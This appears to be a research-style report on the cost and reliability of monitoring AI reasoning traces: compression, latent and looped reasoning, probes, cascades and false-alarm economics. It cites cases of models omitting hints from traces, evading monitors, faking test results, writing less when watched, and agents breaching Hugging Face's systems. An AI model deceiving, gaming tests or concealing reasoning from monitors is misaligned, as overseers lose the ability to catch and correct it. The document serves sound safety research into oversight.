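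Another study of length penalties found more harm. NeuronFeed reported that compressed traces mentioned misleading hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often, although the hints swayed the final answers almost as much as before. The share of misleading influences that the monitor spotted fell from 69% to 49% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 60% to 48% for a smaller one. The researchers also deleted random sentences from full traces to match the length of the compressed ones. The compressed traces mentioned the hints less often than these randomly shortened traces did, so training had disproportionately removed the sentences that mentioned hints.

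That study called its measure faithfulness, but whether a trace mentions a hint is much closer to what Lewis-Lim and colleagues call monitorability. The results therefore conflict, though less than the labels suggest, because both studies found substantial losses under heavy compression. The kind of cue may explain some of the remaining conflict. A model helping someone make a decision has reason to begin by describing that person, as even the shortest traces in the user-preference test did, while a stray hint in an exam question is easier to leave out.

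Earlier evidence was also mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite one study in which a word-count penalty had no consistent effect, although some models learned to cheat while reasoning in Chinese. Another study they cite found harm in toy tasks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues couldn't test long agent sessions themselves, because even 32-billion-parameter models failed to complete the tasks reliably. How length penalties affect agents like the one with the invoices is still unknown.

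### Reasoning that produces no text

Normally a model converts its final internal state into a token, then reads that token back in before producing the next. Latent reasoning skips the conversion:

1. The model reads the prompt and a marker that begins its reasoning.
2. It computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, and feeds this straight back in as the next input.
3. It repeats this for a small number of steps.
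4. After a marker that ends the reasoning, it writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

Latent reasoning needs far fewer steps than a written trace. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, August 2026) tested it on a language model with one billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics, latent reasoning kept most of the benefit of written reasoning. Versions of the model scored 25.5% with no reasoning, about 56% with either of two latent methods and 61.9% with written reasoning.

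They then tested whether monitors could tell when a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer. The hint was always the correct answer, so a monitor couldn't identify hint-following by looking for mistakes. They measured performance as the chance that a monitor would rate a random case of hint-following as more suspicious than a random one without it, which is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses.

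In mathematics, written traces often revealed that the model had followed a hint, because the working led to one number and the model gave another as its answer. This mismatch appeared in 79% of hint-following cases and 4% of the others. The latent models had no written trace, but the researchers could translate their internal states into the nearest matching words. The translations were messy but often contained numbers from the calculation. A monitor trained on these translations did about as well as one reading written traces.

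The translations helped little on common-sense questions. Most were unreadable fragments, and a decoder trained to put one model's states into words produced the same pattern every time, beginning with "People". Written traces didn't help much either, since a model can easily write a plausible argument for whichever option the hint suggests. When the researchers swapped in reasoning from unrelated questions, so that it didn't match the answer, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

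Activation probes, which read internal states directly, were the most consistently successful monitors. For the latent models, though, they did much worse on an unfamiliar set of common-sense questions. One probe fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, although the probe for the same model scored 0.85 on unfamiliar mathematics.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to internal states mattered more than whether the reasoning was visible. That is encouraging for providers, but a probe still can't fully replace a trace. Deployers of closed models can't see the internal states a probe needs. The researchers also trained the probes on labelled examples of one known behaviour, whereas a written trace can reveal a plan nobody thought to look for. They had fine-tuned the models to follow hints, and results from a one-billion-parameter model may not apply to a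 frontier model.

### Two kinds of monitorability tax

A developer can also make less reasoning visible, without a length penalty or latent reasoning, by running a larger model at a low reasoning setting. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning internally before it writes anything.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training a family of models of different sizes, using about a hundred times more computing power to pretrain the largest than the smallest. They gave each model the same kind of reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding, then ran it at several levels of reasoning effort. This let them compare the monitorability of large and small models at the same average score on standard tests.

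*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a smaller model reasoning for longer could come close to the capability of a larger model reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor, but used more computing power. Suppose a large model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens at four units of computing per token, and a small one needs 8,000 tokens at one unit each. The small model uses twice as much computing, 8,000 units instead of 4,000. Its monitor also has eight times as much reasoning to read, so checking it costs more too.

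A developer willing to use the extra computing could instead let the large model think for longer, so choosing the small model means giving up a little capability for a more readable trace. OpenAI calls both the extra computing and the lost capability a "monitorability tax". Guan and colleagues trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model didn't fit the trend. They also left out the time users spend waiting, which could matter a great deal when the number of tokens increases eightfold.

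Baker and colleagues had used the phrase differently in March 2025. Their tax was the early improvement in behaviour that a developer gives up by not training on the trace, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its cheating. This tax affects the model that training produces, whereas the later one adds to the cost of every answer.

Length penalties penalize a model for how much it writes, regardless of content. A developer could therefore keep its promise never to reward traces for looking innocent and still train the model to leave reasoning out of them.

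Keeping reasoning traces out of the training signal also takes careful engineering. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the trace to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was at least the company's second independent incident of this kind.

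### The dispute over Astra

In early September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of Astra with "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer. In this design, a token passes through the same block of layers several times before the model produces the next token. The computation inside the loop doesn't appear as text, but the model can still write a trace token by token.

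Looped models are appealing because they are efficient. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* that they had matched ordinary models in studies while using 50% to 90% less computing power, when businesses were complaining about AI bills. He also noted that hidden reasoning is harder for rivals to copy.

Some safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", Gizmodo reported. Several experts Kahn cites were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, thought the reaction was overblown. He pointed to Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs the same 22 layers twice and so works roughly like a 44-layer model. By his account, a model with a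 few loops hides about as much reasoning as an ordinary model with more layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an outside analysis, guessed that Astra has three to four loops, but OpenAI had not given a number.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" but didn't deny that Astra used recurrent depth. According to Kahn, he and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and he promised more details. Constantin reported that he had also warned against a race toward AI that can't be monitored.

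OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, confirmed a "substantial decrease" in how well Astra could be monitored through its trace, compared with earlier models. Most of the gap with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from Astra's shorter traces, which left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Some were empty. When OpenAI compared long traces of similar length from the two models, the gap largely closed on several tests but remained on others. In one health test, the patient's opinion swayed Astra's answers, but Astra's trace gave a reason that sounded independent of that opinion, much as Qwen3-4B's had with the colleagues' opinion.

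Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without a trace, Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on mathematics problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though it warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote far less than when OpenAI didn't mention the monitor, and some successful attacks came with no reasoning text. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

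OpenAI has not confirmed that recurrent depth caused any of this. OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over what it writes in its trace. This is narrower than saying architecture has no effect on monitorability. According to The Deep View's *Why Astra's opacity problem could force a pause*, Pachocki attributed the loss largely to rising intelligence at a press briefing. A more capable model can solve a problem in fewer steps and doesn't need to write them all down.

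None of these explanations involves saving money. As the traces in customer traffic became less informative, OpenAI was paying to check far more of that traffic. It extended misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost". Pachocki said the company was also working on making its models "more verbose in their chain of thought", which would cost more still.

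### Training a model to write informative traces

In October 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, showed that further training can restore some of what compression removes. Their method rewards a trace for making the model's output easier to predict. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the training software calculates how likely each output would be after each of the traces:

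reward = [log(probability of output given its own trace) − log(average probability given every trace in the group)] / output length

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others. The average of all four is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after every trace, the reward would be zero, because knowing which trace the model wrote would not help an observer predict the answer.

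Two additions make the method safer. It concentrates on the least informative traces, so the model can't raise its score by improving traces that were already clear. It also penalises changes to the output that follows a given trace, which discourages the model from inventing a private code. The method never uses a monitor's verdict, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, used a similar reward to prevent the damage in the first place.

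To test whether their method could restore legibility, Anwar and colleagues first used a length penalty to compress the traces of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Another model rated the traces from 0 to 4 on how completely and clearly they explained the output. The average rating on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 before they applied their method.

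| Test questions | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed academic subjects) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

If compression had saved a company 20 cents a request, the company would have to give back about 4 cents to recover just over half of the loss, based on the GPQA result. But rewarding longer traces was competitive with the new method in this test, so much of the benefit may come from restoring some of the text.

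Longer traces alone did little to expose cheating by a model that had learned to hide it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small coding model to evade a monitor until the monitor caught only 1.4% of its cheating. Training with their method raised this to 37.4%, while the false-alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model also cheated in 27% of attempts, down from 86%. A version rewarded only for length wrote traces about as long, but the monitor caught just 3.9% of its cheating. Even with their method, the monitor missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating, and the average trace grew from 53 tokens to 237.

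Anwar and colleagues don't yet know whether the gains would persist after further training or in a model that tries to evade monitoring. Applying the method to agents that work through many steps would also take a lot of compute, because the training software would have to generate and score alternative continuations of long sessions.

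## Which methods make checking cheaper, and what do they miss?

A company can run a cheap monitor on every reasoning trace and an expensive one only on the suspicious traces. This costs about 1% as much as running a frontier agent, but it misses some misbehaviour that the expensive monitor would have caught. When misbehaviour is rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can make human review cost more than the monitoring.

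### Reading a random sample

The simplest way to save money is to check fewer traces. If a company checks a share *s* of its runs, chosen at random, with a monitor whose recall is *r*, it pays *s* times the full cost and expects to catch *s* × *r* of the misbehaviour. False alarms fall in the same proportion as the cost.

Sampling is much better at discovering a habit than at stopping a particular act. The chance of catching at least one of *k* bad runs is

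1 − (1 − *sr*)ᵏ.

In the earlier example, the company checks one run in ten with 75% recall, so it has a 7.5% chance of catching a given faked test but a 79% chance of catching at least one of 20. One catch may be enough to start a search of the company's records, if it kept them.

Catching rare misbehaviour requires a bigger sample. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of a million runs. At the earlier price of 11.2 cents a check, having GPT-6.2 Astra read all million traces would cost $112,000. Reading 1% of them would cost $1,120 and, at 75% recall, give a 53% chance of catching at least one bad run. Reading 5% would cost $5,600 and raise the chance to 98%. The company would then almost certainly learn that it had a problem, but it would miss about 96 of the 100 bad runs.

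Sampling an agent's whole sessions, rather than individual steps, keeps its actions together with the plans that explain them. A monitor that reads one step in ten might see the invoice agent's edit but miss the plan behind it. A company can also concentrate on risky work by checking, say, every session that can change live software and 1% of the rest. If one session in 20 has that access, the company checks about 6% of all sessions. This works only if the company has guessed correctly where the risk lies.

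### A small monitor trained for the job

A company can use a smaller model to read all of its traces instead of reading fewer of them. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a monitor with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned from an open Qwen model. The user writes a description of what to look for, which can be specific (did this hint from an authority push the model towards answer B?) or general (does the model give in to outside pressure?). The monitor returns the probability that the description applies, without writing out a verdict, so nearly all of its cost comes from reading.

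The training data consisted of 17,812 questions in 11 categories, made by pairing 8,796 traces with descriptions. Some categories concern ability, such as whether the model followed its instructions, and others concern misconduct, such as sabotage. The same trace could be a positive example for one description and a negative example for another, which taught the monitor to answer the question it was given.

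Yan and colleagues tested it on 15,971 traces and scored it by multiplying recall by the share of innocent cases it left alone:

score = recall × (1 − false-alarm rate) × 100

The monitor in the invoice example, with 75% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, would score 71. Flagging cases by coin toss would score 25. The table gives the score for specific descriptions first, then for general ones. GPT-5.6 Luna is older than the GPT-6 Luna priced earlier.

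| Monitor | All 11 categories | Reward hacking | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OwlSight | 70 / 67 | 18 / 41 | 49 / 46 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 68 / 55 | 41 / 3 | 59 / 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53 / 53 | 11 / 58 | 41 / 65 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 49 / 41 | 44 / 0 | 56 / 51 |

OwlSight has the best average score, and its lead is large on general descriptions. But high scores in categories such as jailbreaks, where it scored over 90, raise its average considerably. At least one of these other models beat it on reward hacking and deception, the two kinds of misbehaviour in the invoice example, whether the descriptions were general or specific. On specific descriptions of reward hacking, it scored worse than chance.

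Some of that weakness may be fixable. Each monitor used a single cut-off for all 11 categories, so a company that cared only about reward hacking could choose a better cut-off for that category. Results also depend on how the descriptions are worded. Qwen3.8-Flash scored 41 on reward hacking with specific descriptions and 3 with general ones, while Luna did far better with the general ones. A company that tested only one wording could end up with a monitor that barely works.

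OwlSight's probabilities also need careful interpretation. When the researchers gave it traces containing sabotage along with the right description, its average score was 1.00. With a description that didn't apply, the average was still 0.83. OwlSight nearly always ranked the right description higher, but a company using a fixed cut-off might get an alarm for the wrong offence.

OwlSight still worked fairly well when the researchers rewrote traces to be shorter or vaguer. Its averages fell from 70 and 67 to 66 and 61 for shortened traces, and to 63 and 56 for vaguer ones. But the rewrites preserved the meaning, so the test doesn't cover an agent that leaves out its plan entirely, as the one trained by Baker and colleagues did.

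The monitor reads the task's context and the trace, but not the final answer or what the tools returned. It would therefore have missed the agent that invented a user's answers to interview questions.

A model this small should cost about as little to run as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which added 0.2% to the agent's bill in the earlier example, though the company has to host it. The savings are smaller for long sessions. OwlSight's training method splits a long trace into overlapping windows of about 33,000 tokens and repeats the context in each one. If the context takes up 20,000 tokens, each window has room for only 13,000 tokens of the trace, so a 100,000-token trace would need at least eight windows. A company that ran the monitor this way would process about 260,000 tokens instead of 120,000.

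### Stopping bad reasoning while the model writes it

A streaming monitor reads the trace as the model produces it and can stop the run before it finishes. In *Beyond Content Safety* (March 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues built one by giving an ordinary language model detailed instructions, without training it. Their software splits the trace into steps at each blank line, or after 512 tokens if none appears, and sends the monitor each new step with the original problem and all earlier steps. If the monitor finds a fault, it outputs the type of fault, the offending text and an explanation, and the software stops the model.

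The monitor checks for six faults: misreading the task, invalid logic, miscalculation, repeating the same reasoning, going off topic and stating a conclusion without support. These faults can occur by accident, but an attacker can also cause them. One kind of attack steers the reasoning towards a wrong answer, and another traps the model in endless reasoning to increase the cost of running it.

With Gemini 3 Flash as the monitor, the system found the exact step where the reasoning first went wrong in 92% of 600 faulty traces. Invalid logic was the hardest fault to locate, at 77%. The best competing method, a model trained to grade steps in mathematics, found the exact step in 74% of traces. On two collections of correct reasoning, the monitor wrongly flagged 2.1% and 5.8% of traces. With an open-weight Qwen model as the monitor, the system still located 90% of faults, so the method doesn't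 depend on an expensive monitor.

Stopping early made responses much shorter under attack. One attack made a small DeepSeek model write an average of 8,192 tokens. The monitor stopped it after 52, reducing the time from 428 seconds to less than four. Another attack produced 939 tokens without the monitor and 273 with it. On ordinary grade-school mathematics, a larger DeepSeek model's average response took 14% less time with the monitor, probably because it cut off faulty reasoning. That model's accuracy rose slightly on those problems but fell from 85.0% to 82.3% on a broader exam.

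These token counts cover only the model under watch. The monitor re-reads the history at every step, as in the agent sessions priced earlier, and here the steps are only paragraphs. For a 2,000-token prompt and a 10,000-token trace in 20 equal steps, it would read

20 × 2,000 + 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 145,000 tokens.

| Monitor | One reading at the end | Reading at every step | Share of the agent's 45.6¢ bill |
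|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.14¢ | 1.5¢ | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.4¢ | 15¢ | 32% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 11.2¢ | 116¢ | 254% |

The last two columns exclude the verdicts and assume no caching, although caching would remove most of the repetition. If the model wrote in 100-token paragraphs, the monitor would read nearly five times as much again. Whether early stopping saves money overall therefore depends on how often reasoning goes badly wrong, which is far more common during an attack than in ordinary use.

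The monitor also looks for bad reasoning rather than bad intentions, and the invoice agent's plan was logically sound. To avoid false alarms, Wang and colleagues told the monitor to ignore speculation and self-questioning and to judge only definite conclusions. That makes sense for mathematics, where a model has to try out ideas. But "I could rewrite the test so that it always passes" is phrased as speculation, so the same rule might let it through. A company could rewrite the instructions to cover deception, but it would have to measure recall and false alarms again.

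Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose a monitor mistakenly flags one step in 500, and the errors are independent. If every flag stopped the run, the monitor would interrupt about 2% of good ten-step runs but 63% of good 500-step runs. In a long agent session, the company would probably want a second check before a flag stopped the run.

### Training the agent to announce its answers

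Most of a monitor's work is finding the few places in a trace where something important changes. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu, 2026) trains models to mark those places themselves. The models write one marker before stating a new working answer and others to signal that they will continue or stop reasoning. Simple software can find the markers and read the answers without a language model.

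To create the training data, the researchers cut off existing traces at every step and asked the model for its best answer so far. They inserted these answers into the traces wherever the answer changed, then fine-tuned the model on the result. They did this with two open models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. Neither lost accuracy, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics rose from 62.5% to 69.2%. Prompting a model to use the markers didn't work, so only someone who can train the agent can use the method.

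The markers made early stopping easier to learn. The researchers trained a small monitor to decide, at each new answer, whether the agent should continue. One version received only the sequence of answers and the number of lines between them, and it eliminated up to 50% of wasted reasoning in mathematics. Reasoning counted as wasted if it came after the correct answer first appeared or never reached one. If 40% of an agent's tokens were wasted, the company could save at most 20% of the total at that rate. Stopping early was fairly safe, because the agents abandoned a correct answer in less than 3% of traces.

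Cui and colleagues also tested the markers for safety in a grid game in which the agent must collect objects without breaking rules such as "avoid water". A language model trained to label the reasoning as safe or unsafe was unreliable, scoring at most 66% with the markers and 49% without them on a measure that combines precision and recall.

A checker built from fixed rules scored 99.5%. When the agent chose an unsafe move, the software replaced it with the last safe move the agent had considered, if there was one. The software found one in more than 80% of these cases, and the agent's success rate rose from 46% to 96%. As a result, the agent played more cautiously, and its average reward before penalties for breaking too many rules fell from 4.64 to 3.99.

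This arrangement costs almost nothing to run where a company can write the rule down. A rule against editing test files without permission would have stopped the invoice agent as soon as the edit appeared as its working answer. It would also have stopped honest edits, and it would have missed the false claim that all 40 tests passed. The markers show what the agent proposes to do, so they help less when the action looks ordinary and the problem is the agent's reason for it.

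### Reading internal states

An activation probe avoids the cost of a second language model by reusing calculations that the first one has already made. As the agent processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers. A simple probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability:

probability = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*)

The *h* values come from the model, the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If a layer has 8,000 numbers, the probe needs about 8,000 multiplications per token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs roughly 100 billion multiplications, so the probe adds less than one ten-millionth to the computation.

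Goodfire, an interpretability company that sells this kind of monitoring, reportedly cut the cost of checking a million exchanges from about $200,000 to $185 in October 2026, with 93% detection. A drop in cost is plausible because a probe needs so little arithmetic, but a company choosing a monitor should want an independent test on its own kind of traffic, and the false-alarm rate. If the probe wrongly flagged 1% of the million exchanges and people reviewed each flag at the earlier cost of $5, the reviews would cost about $50,000, or 270 times as much as the probe.

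A probe requires access to the model's internals. A text monitor can work from a copy of the trace, but a probe reads numbers that exist only briefly in the memory of the chips running the model, and commercial interfaces return text rather than these numbers. A provider can run probes on its own models, as OpenAI does, and a deployer can run them on an open model it hosts. A deployer that rents a closed model can use a probe only if the provider offers the probe's score as a service.

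Even the company running a model has to do engineering work to collect the model's internal states. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* explains that the optimisations that make modern servers fast also make these states harder to collect, so engineers can't just "hook the model and save the tensors". Without those optimisations, a server might process 100 tokens a second, and collecting internal states for 3 billion tokens would take about a year of continuous computing. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source server, to reach the tens of thousands of tokens a second it needed for frontier models.

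Storing the activations that probes read is impractical at scale. For a 10,000-token trace, 8,000 numbers per token at two bytes each take up 160 megabytes, while the text takes up about 40 kilobytes. A provider that later wants to check for something new will probably have to run the stored text through the model again, which costs about as much as having that model read it as a monitor. Probes are therefore cheapest when the provider knows in advance what to look for.

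The main weakness of probes is that they recognise patterns like those in their training examples and can fail when the setting changes. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, one probe did little better than guessing on unfamiliar common-sense questions. A probe's weights refer to one model's internal numbers, so the company has to train new probes for each new model. A probe also returns only a score, such as 0.97, and someone has to work out the reason for it, whereas a text monitor can quote the sentence in which the agent planned its fake test.

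### Passing suspicious cases up a cascade

A cascade uses a cheap monitor to decide which cases deserve an expensive one. Its average cost per request is

cost of first check + share passed on × cost of second check.

Suppose the first check costs 0.1 cents, about the price of having gpt-oss-safeguard-20b read the request priced earlier. It sends 2% of requests on to a 20-cent review, about the price of having Astra think for 2,000 tokens before deciding. The average cost is 0.1 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.5 cents per request, or 1% of the agent's bill. Sending every request to the 20-cent review would cost 40 times as much.

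In a two-monitor cascade, the second monitor checks only what the first one flags, so misbehaviour goes undetected if either one misses it. If the first catches 93% of bad cases and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches 0.93 × 0.95, or about 88%. Even a perfect second monitor couldn't raise the total above 93%.

Once the first check is cheap, making it cheaper saves little. Replacing the 0.1-cent check with a probe at Goodfire's reported price would reduce the average only from 0.5 to 0.42 cents, because the second stage accounts for most of the cost. A company could raise recall by lowering the first monitor's cut-off, which would add 0.2 cents to the average for each extra percentage point of traffic passed to the second stage. Passing on 5% of cases instead of 2% would raise the average to 1.1 cents, still under 3% of the agent's bill, and might be well worth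 it if the first monitor was missing a lot.

The two monitors in a cascade should preferably have different blind spots, but the benefit is limited because the second monitor only checks traces that the first one flags. A strong text monitor might recognise a new kind of deception that no probe had been trained to detect, but only if the probe scores the trace high enough to pass it on. A company can reduce this problem by running two different cheap checks and passing on anything that either one flags, though this means more reviews. It can also send a small random sample of traces straight to the second stage.

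Escalation takes time, so a cascade may be too slow to approve every action before it happens, but a late alarm can still be useful. Yan and colleagues cite OpenAI's analysis of an incident in which its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the analysis, a trace monitor would have detected the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. A cascade that took an hour would have been fast enough for an attack that developed that slowly.

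### Paying people to read false alarms

If one run in 10,000 involves misbehaviour, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag about 100 innocent runs for every bad one:

9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Even if the monitor catches every real case, at $5 for a five-minute review the company would spend about $500 reviewing harmless runs for each bad one. Averaged over all runs, human review would cost 5 cents a run, ten times the computing cost of the cascade.

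The table shows the effect of the final false-alarm rate on a million runs, of which 100 are bad and the cascade catches 88.

| Final false-alarm rate | False alarms | False alarms per real catch | Cost of human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 113 | $50,400 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 11 | $5,400 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1.1 | $900 |

The cascade's computing costs $5,000 for the same million runs, so human review costs more than computing unless the false-alarm rate is below about 0.1%. Very few monitors achieve a rate that low on their own. The streaming monitor's best rate was 2.1%, on tidy mathematical reasoning.

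Two monitoring stages can together achieve a low false-alarm rate. The first passes on 20,000 runs, including 93 bad ones. If the second wrongly flags 1% of the harmless runs it receives, about 200 remain, and the final false-alarm rate is 0.02%. People would review fewer than 300 runs, at a cost of about $1,400. But a run that one monitor flags is likely to be flagged by another, so 1% may be too low. At 10%, people would have to review about 2,100 runs for more than $10,000, twice the computing bill.

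A stricter cut-off would also reduce the number of reviews, but it would lower recall. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents raised at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, which puts it near the bottom row of the table.

Reviewers also make mistakes, particularly if nearly everything they see is innocent. If they recognised 90% of the real cases that reached them, the share caught overall would fall from 88% to 80%. Five minutes may also be too short to establish what happened in a session with hundreds of steps. A text monitor can save the reviewer time by quoting the relevant passage, so some of the money saved by using a probe instead is spent on longer reviews.

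Bad runs are rare, which makes most alarms false and also makes it expensive to measure what the whole system misses. In this example, the cascade clears 12 bad runs among nearly a million. A random audit of 10,000 cleared runs, at 20 cents each, would cost $2,000 and have only an 11% chance of including even one of them. OpenAI audits its current internal traffic, but it also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which is a much cheaper way to estimate recall.

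## What would monitoring at no net cost require?

Monitoring has no net cost if the money it saves and the losses it prevents add up to at least what it costs. A half-cent cascade can plausibly meet that test for agents that can do expensive damage. A frontier monitor that reads every session is much less likely to. Even when a monitor would meet the test, a company may turn it down if most of the losses it prevents would fall on other people.

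"Cost-neutral" can mean three different things, each with its own condition:

| Meaning | Condition |
|---|---|
| No higher price for the customer | price with monitoring ≤ price without it |
| No extra computing overall | computing the monitor uses ≤ computing it saves |
| No higher expected cost | cost of monitoring and false alarms ≤ expected loss it prevents |

A provider can meet only one of the conditions, for example by paying for the monitoring itself. The customer's price then stays the same, even though the monitor saves no computing power and prevents no losses.

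### Keeping the price the same

When OpenAI announced that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered, a spokesperson said customers would not be charged for it because the cost came from internal research, The Next Web reported. OpenAI made that promise before it released Astra and later extended monitoring to customers' use of the model, so the promise may not apply to customer traffic.

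A provider can go on absorbing the cost as long as

monitoring cost ≤ revenue − other costs − the profit it needs.

Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion from August to December 2025 and spent $4 billion on computing power to run its models. A 20% overhead on that spending would have cost $800 million, or 40% of the remaining $2 billion, which also had to cover OpenAI's other costs. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* gives a higher margin, with OpenAI keeping about 70% of its revenue by October 2025 after paying for the servers its paying users needed. A 20% overhead would add $6 to the $30 of server costs per $100 of revenue, reducing the margin to 64%. These margins exclude the cost of serving free ChatGPT users, whose traces a monitor with full coverage would also have to read.

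eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* points out that the cost of monitoring comes out of the provider's margin. OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030. A provider in that position has a strong incentive to monitor less, even if it keeps its price steady.

### Saving as much computing as the monitor uses

Early stopping could free up enough computing power to run an inexpensive monitor. Suppose 40% of a 10,000-token trace is wasted and software cuts half of that waste, Cui and colleagues' best result in mathematics. That saves 2,000 tokens, or 8 cents at Astra's price. A Claude Haiku check of the shorter trace and the answer would cost 1.2 cents, leaving the company 6.8 cents ahead. An Astra check would cost 9.6 cents, slightly more than the saving. Prices are only a rough guide to computing power, but the price gap between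 the two monitors is large.

However, Cui and colleagues got the savings from a monitor that saw only the agent's successive answers, not from the safety check. A version that read the full reasoning learned to stop the agent just before it would have stopped anyway, so it was much worse at cutting off unproductive reasoning. The monitor that saves the most money therefore reads none of the text in which an agent might plan to cheat. A company could keep the 8 cents in savings and avoid spending 1.2 cents on the safety check.

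The savings may also be smaller outside mathematics. Cui and colleagues trained and tested the efficiency monitor on traces they had already generated, so it never had to stop a running agent. When they separately tried to make two agents stop reasoning, both stopped every time in mathematics but only 55% and 64% of the time in a cooking game.

A safety monitor can save computing power by stopping misbehaviour that is also wasteful. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for solutions to a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of them had found the answer they needed days earlier but kept going because they believed the grader would require more. The extra work didn't improve their scores, so stopping them would have saved days of computing as well as preventing harm.

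Monitoring ordinary sessions doesn't save that much. If one session in 10,000 goes wrong and the monitor prevents 80% of the waste, a monitor that costs half a cent per session saves enough computing to cover its cost only if each bad session would otherwise waste at least $62.50, but the 50-step session priced earlier cost about $3 in total.

### Preventing as much loss as the monitor costs

The same calculation works for any kind of loss. Let *m* be the cost of monitoring a session, *q* the probability of misbehaviour, *r* the share of the loss that monitoring prevents and *L* the average loss from a bad session. Monitoring pays if

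*qrL* > *m*, or *L* > *m*/(*qr*).

If one session in 10,000 goes wrong and monitoring prevents 80% of the loss, a monitor that costs 20 cents per session pays for itself only when the average loss per bad session is above 0.20/(0.0001 × 0.8), or $2,500. At half a cent per session, the threshold is $62.50. The average has to include bad sessions that do no damage.

False alarms raise the threshold. If the monitor wrongly flags a share *f* of sessions and each review costs *h*, the condition is roughly

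*L* > (*m* + *fh*)/(*qr*).

The table changes one assumption at a time, with $5 for each review.

| Assumption | 20-cent monitor | Half-cent monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bad session in 10,000, 80% of loss prevented, no false alarms | $2,500 | $62.50 |
| 1 bad session in 100 | $25 | $0.63 |
| 1 bad session in 1,000,000 | $250,000 | $6,250 |
| 20% of loss prevented | $10,000 | $250 |
| 0.02% false alarms | $2,513 | $75 |
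| 1% false alarms | $3,125 | $688 |
| Another 20 cents a session for engineering and administration | $5,000 | $2,563 |

The rate of misbehaviour matters most because it is so uncertain. Transluce found severe monitor evasion in about 1% of public coding sessions, excluding one unusual user. At that rate, a monitor that costs 20 cents per session breaks even if the incidents it prevents would have cost an average of $25 each, or 25 minutes of work by someone who costs $60 an hour. OpenAI's internal monitor raised about one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, which would raise the break-even loss to $2,500 per incident. A company that doesn't know which rate is closer to its own can't tell whether the monitor would pay for itself.

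Engineering costs per session fall with scale. If building and maintaining the system costs $200,000 a year, a deployer with a million sessions a year pays 20 cents per session, 40 times the half-cent computing cost of a cascade. A provider with 100 million sessions would pay a fifth of a cent per session.

A company that already has a cheap monitor should judge a better one by the additional loss it prevents. Suppose the half-cent cascade prevents 80% of the loss and a 20-cent monitor would prevent 90%. The upgrade costs 19.5 cents a session and prevents another 10% of the loss, so it saves money only if the average loss exceeds 0.195/(0.0001 × 0.1), or $19,500. The upgrade would therefore be hard to justify for most tasks.

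### When nobody acts on the alarm

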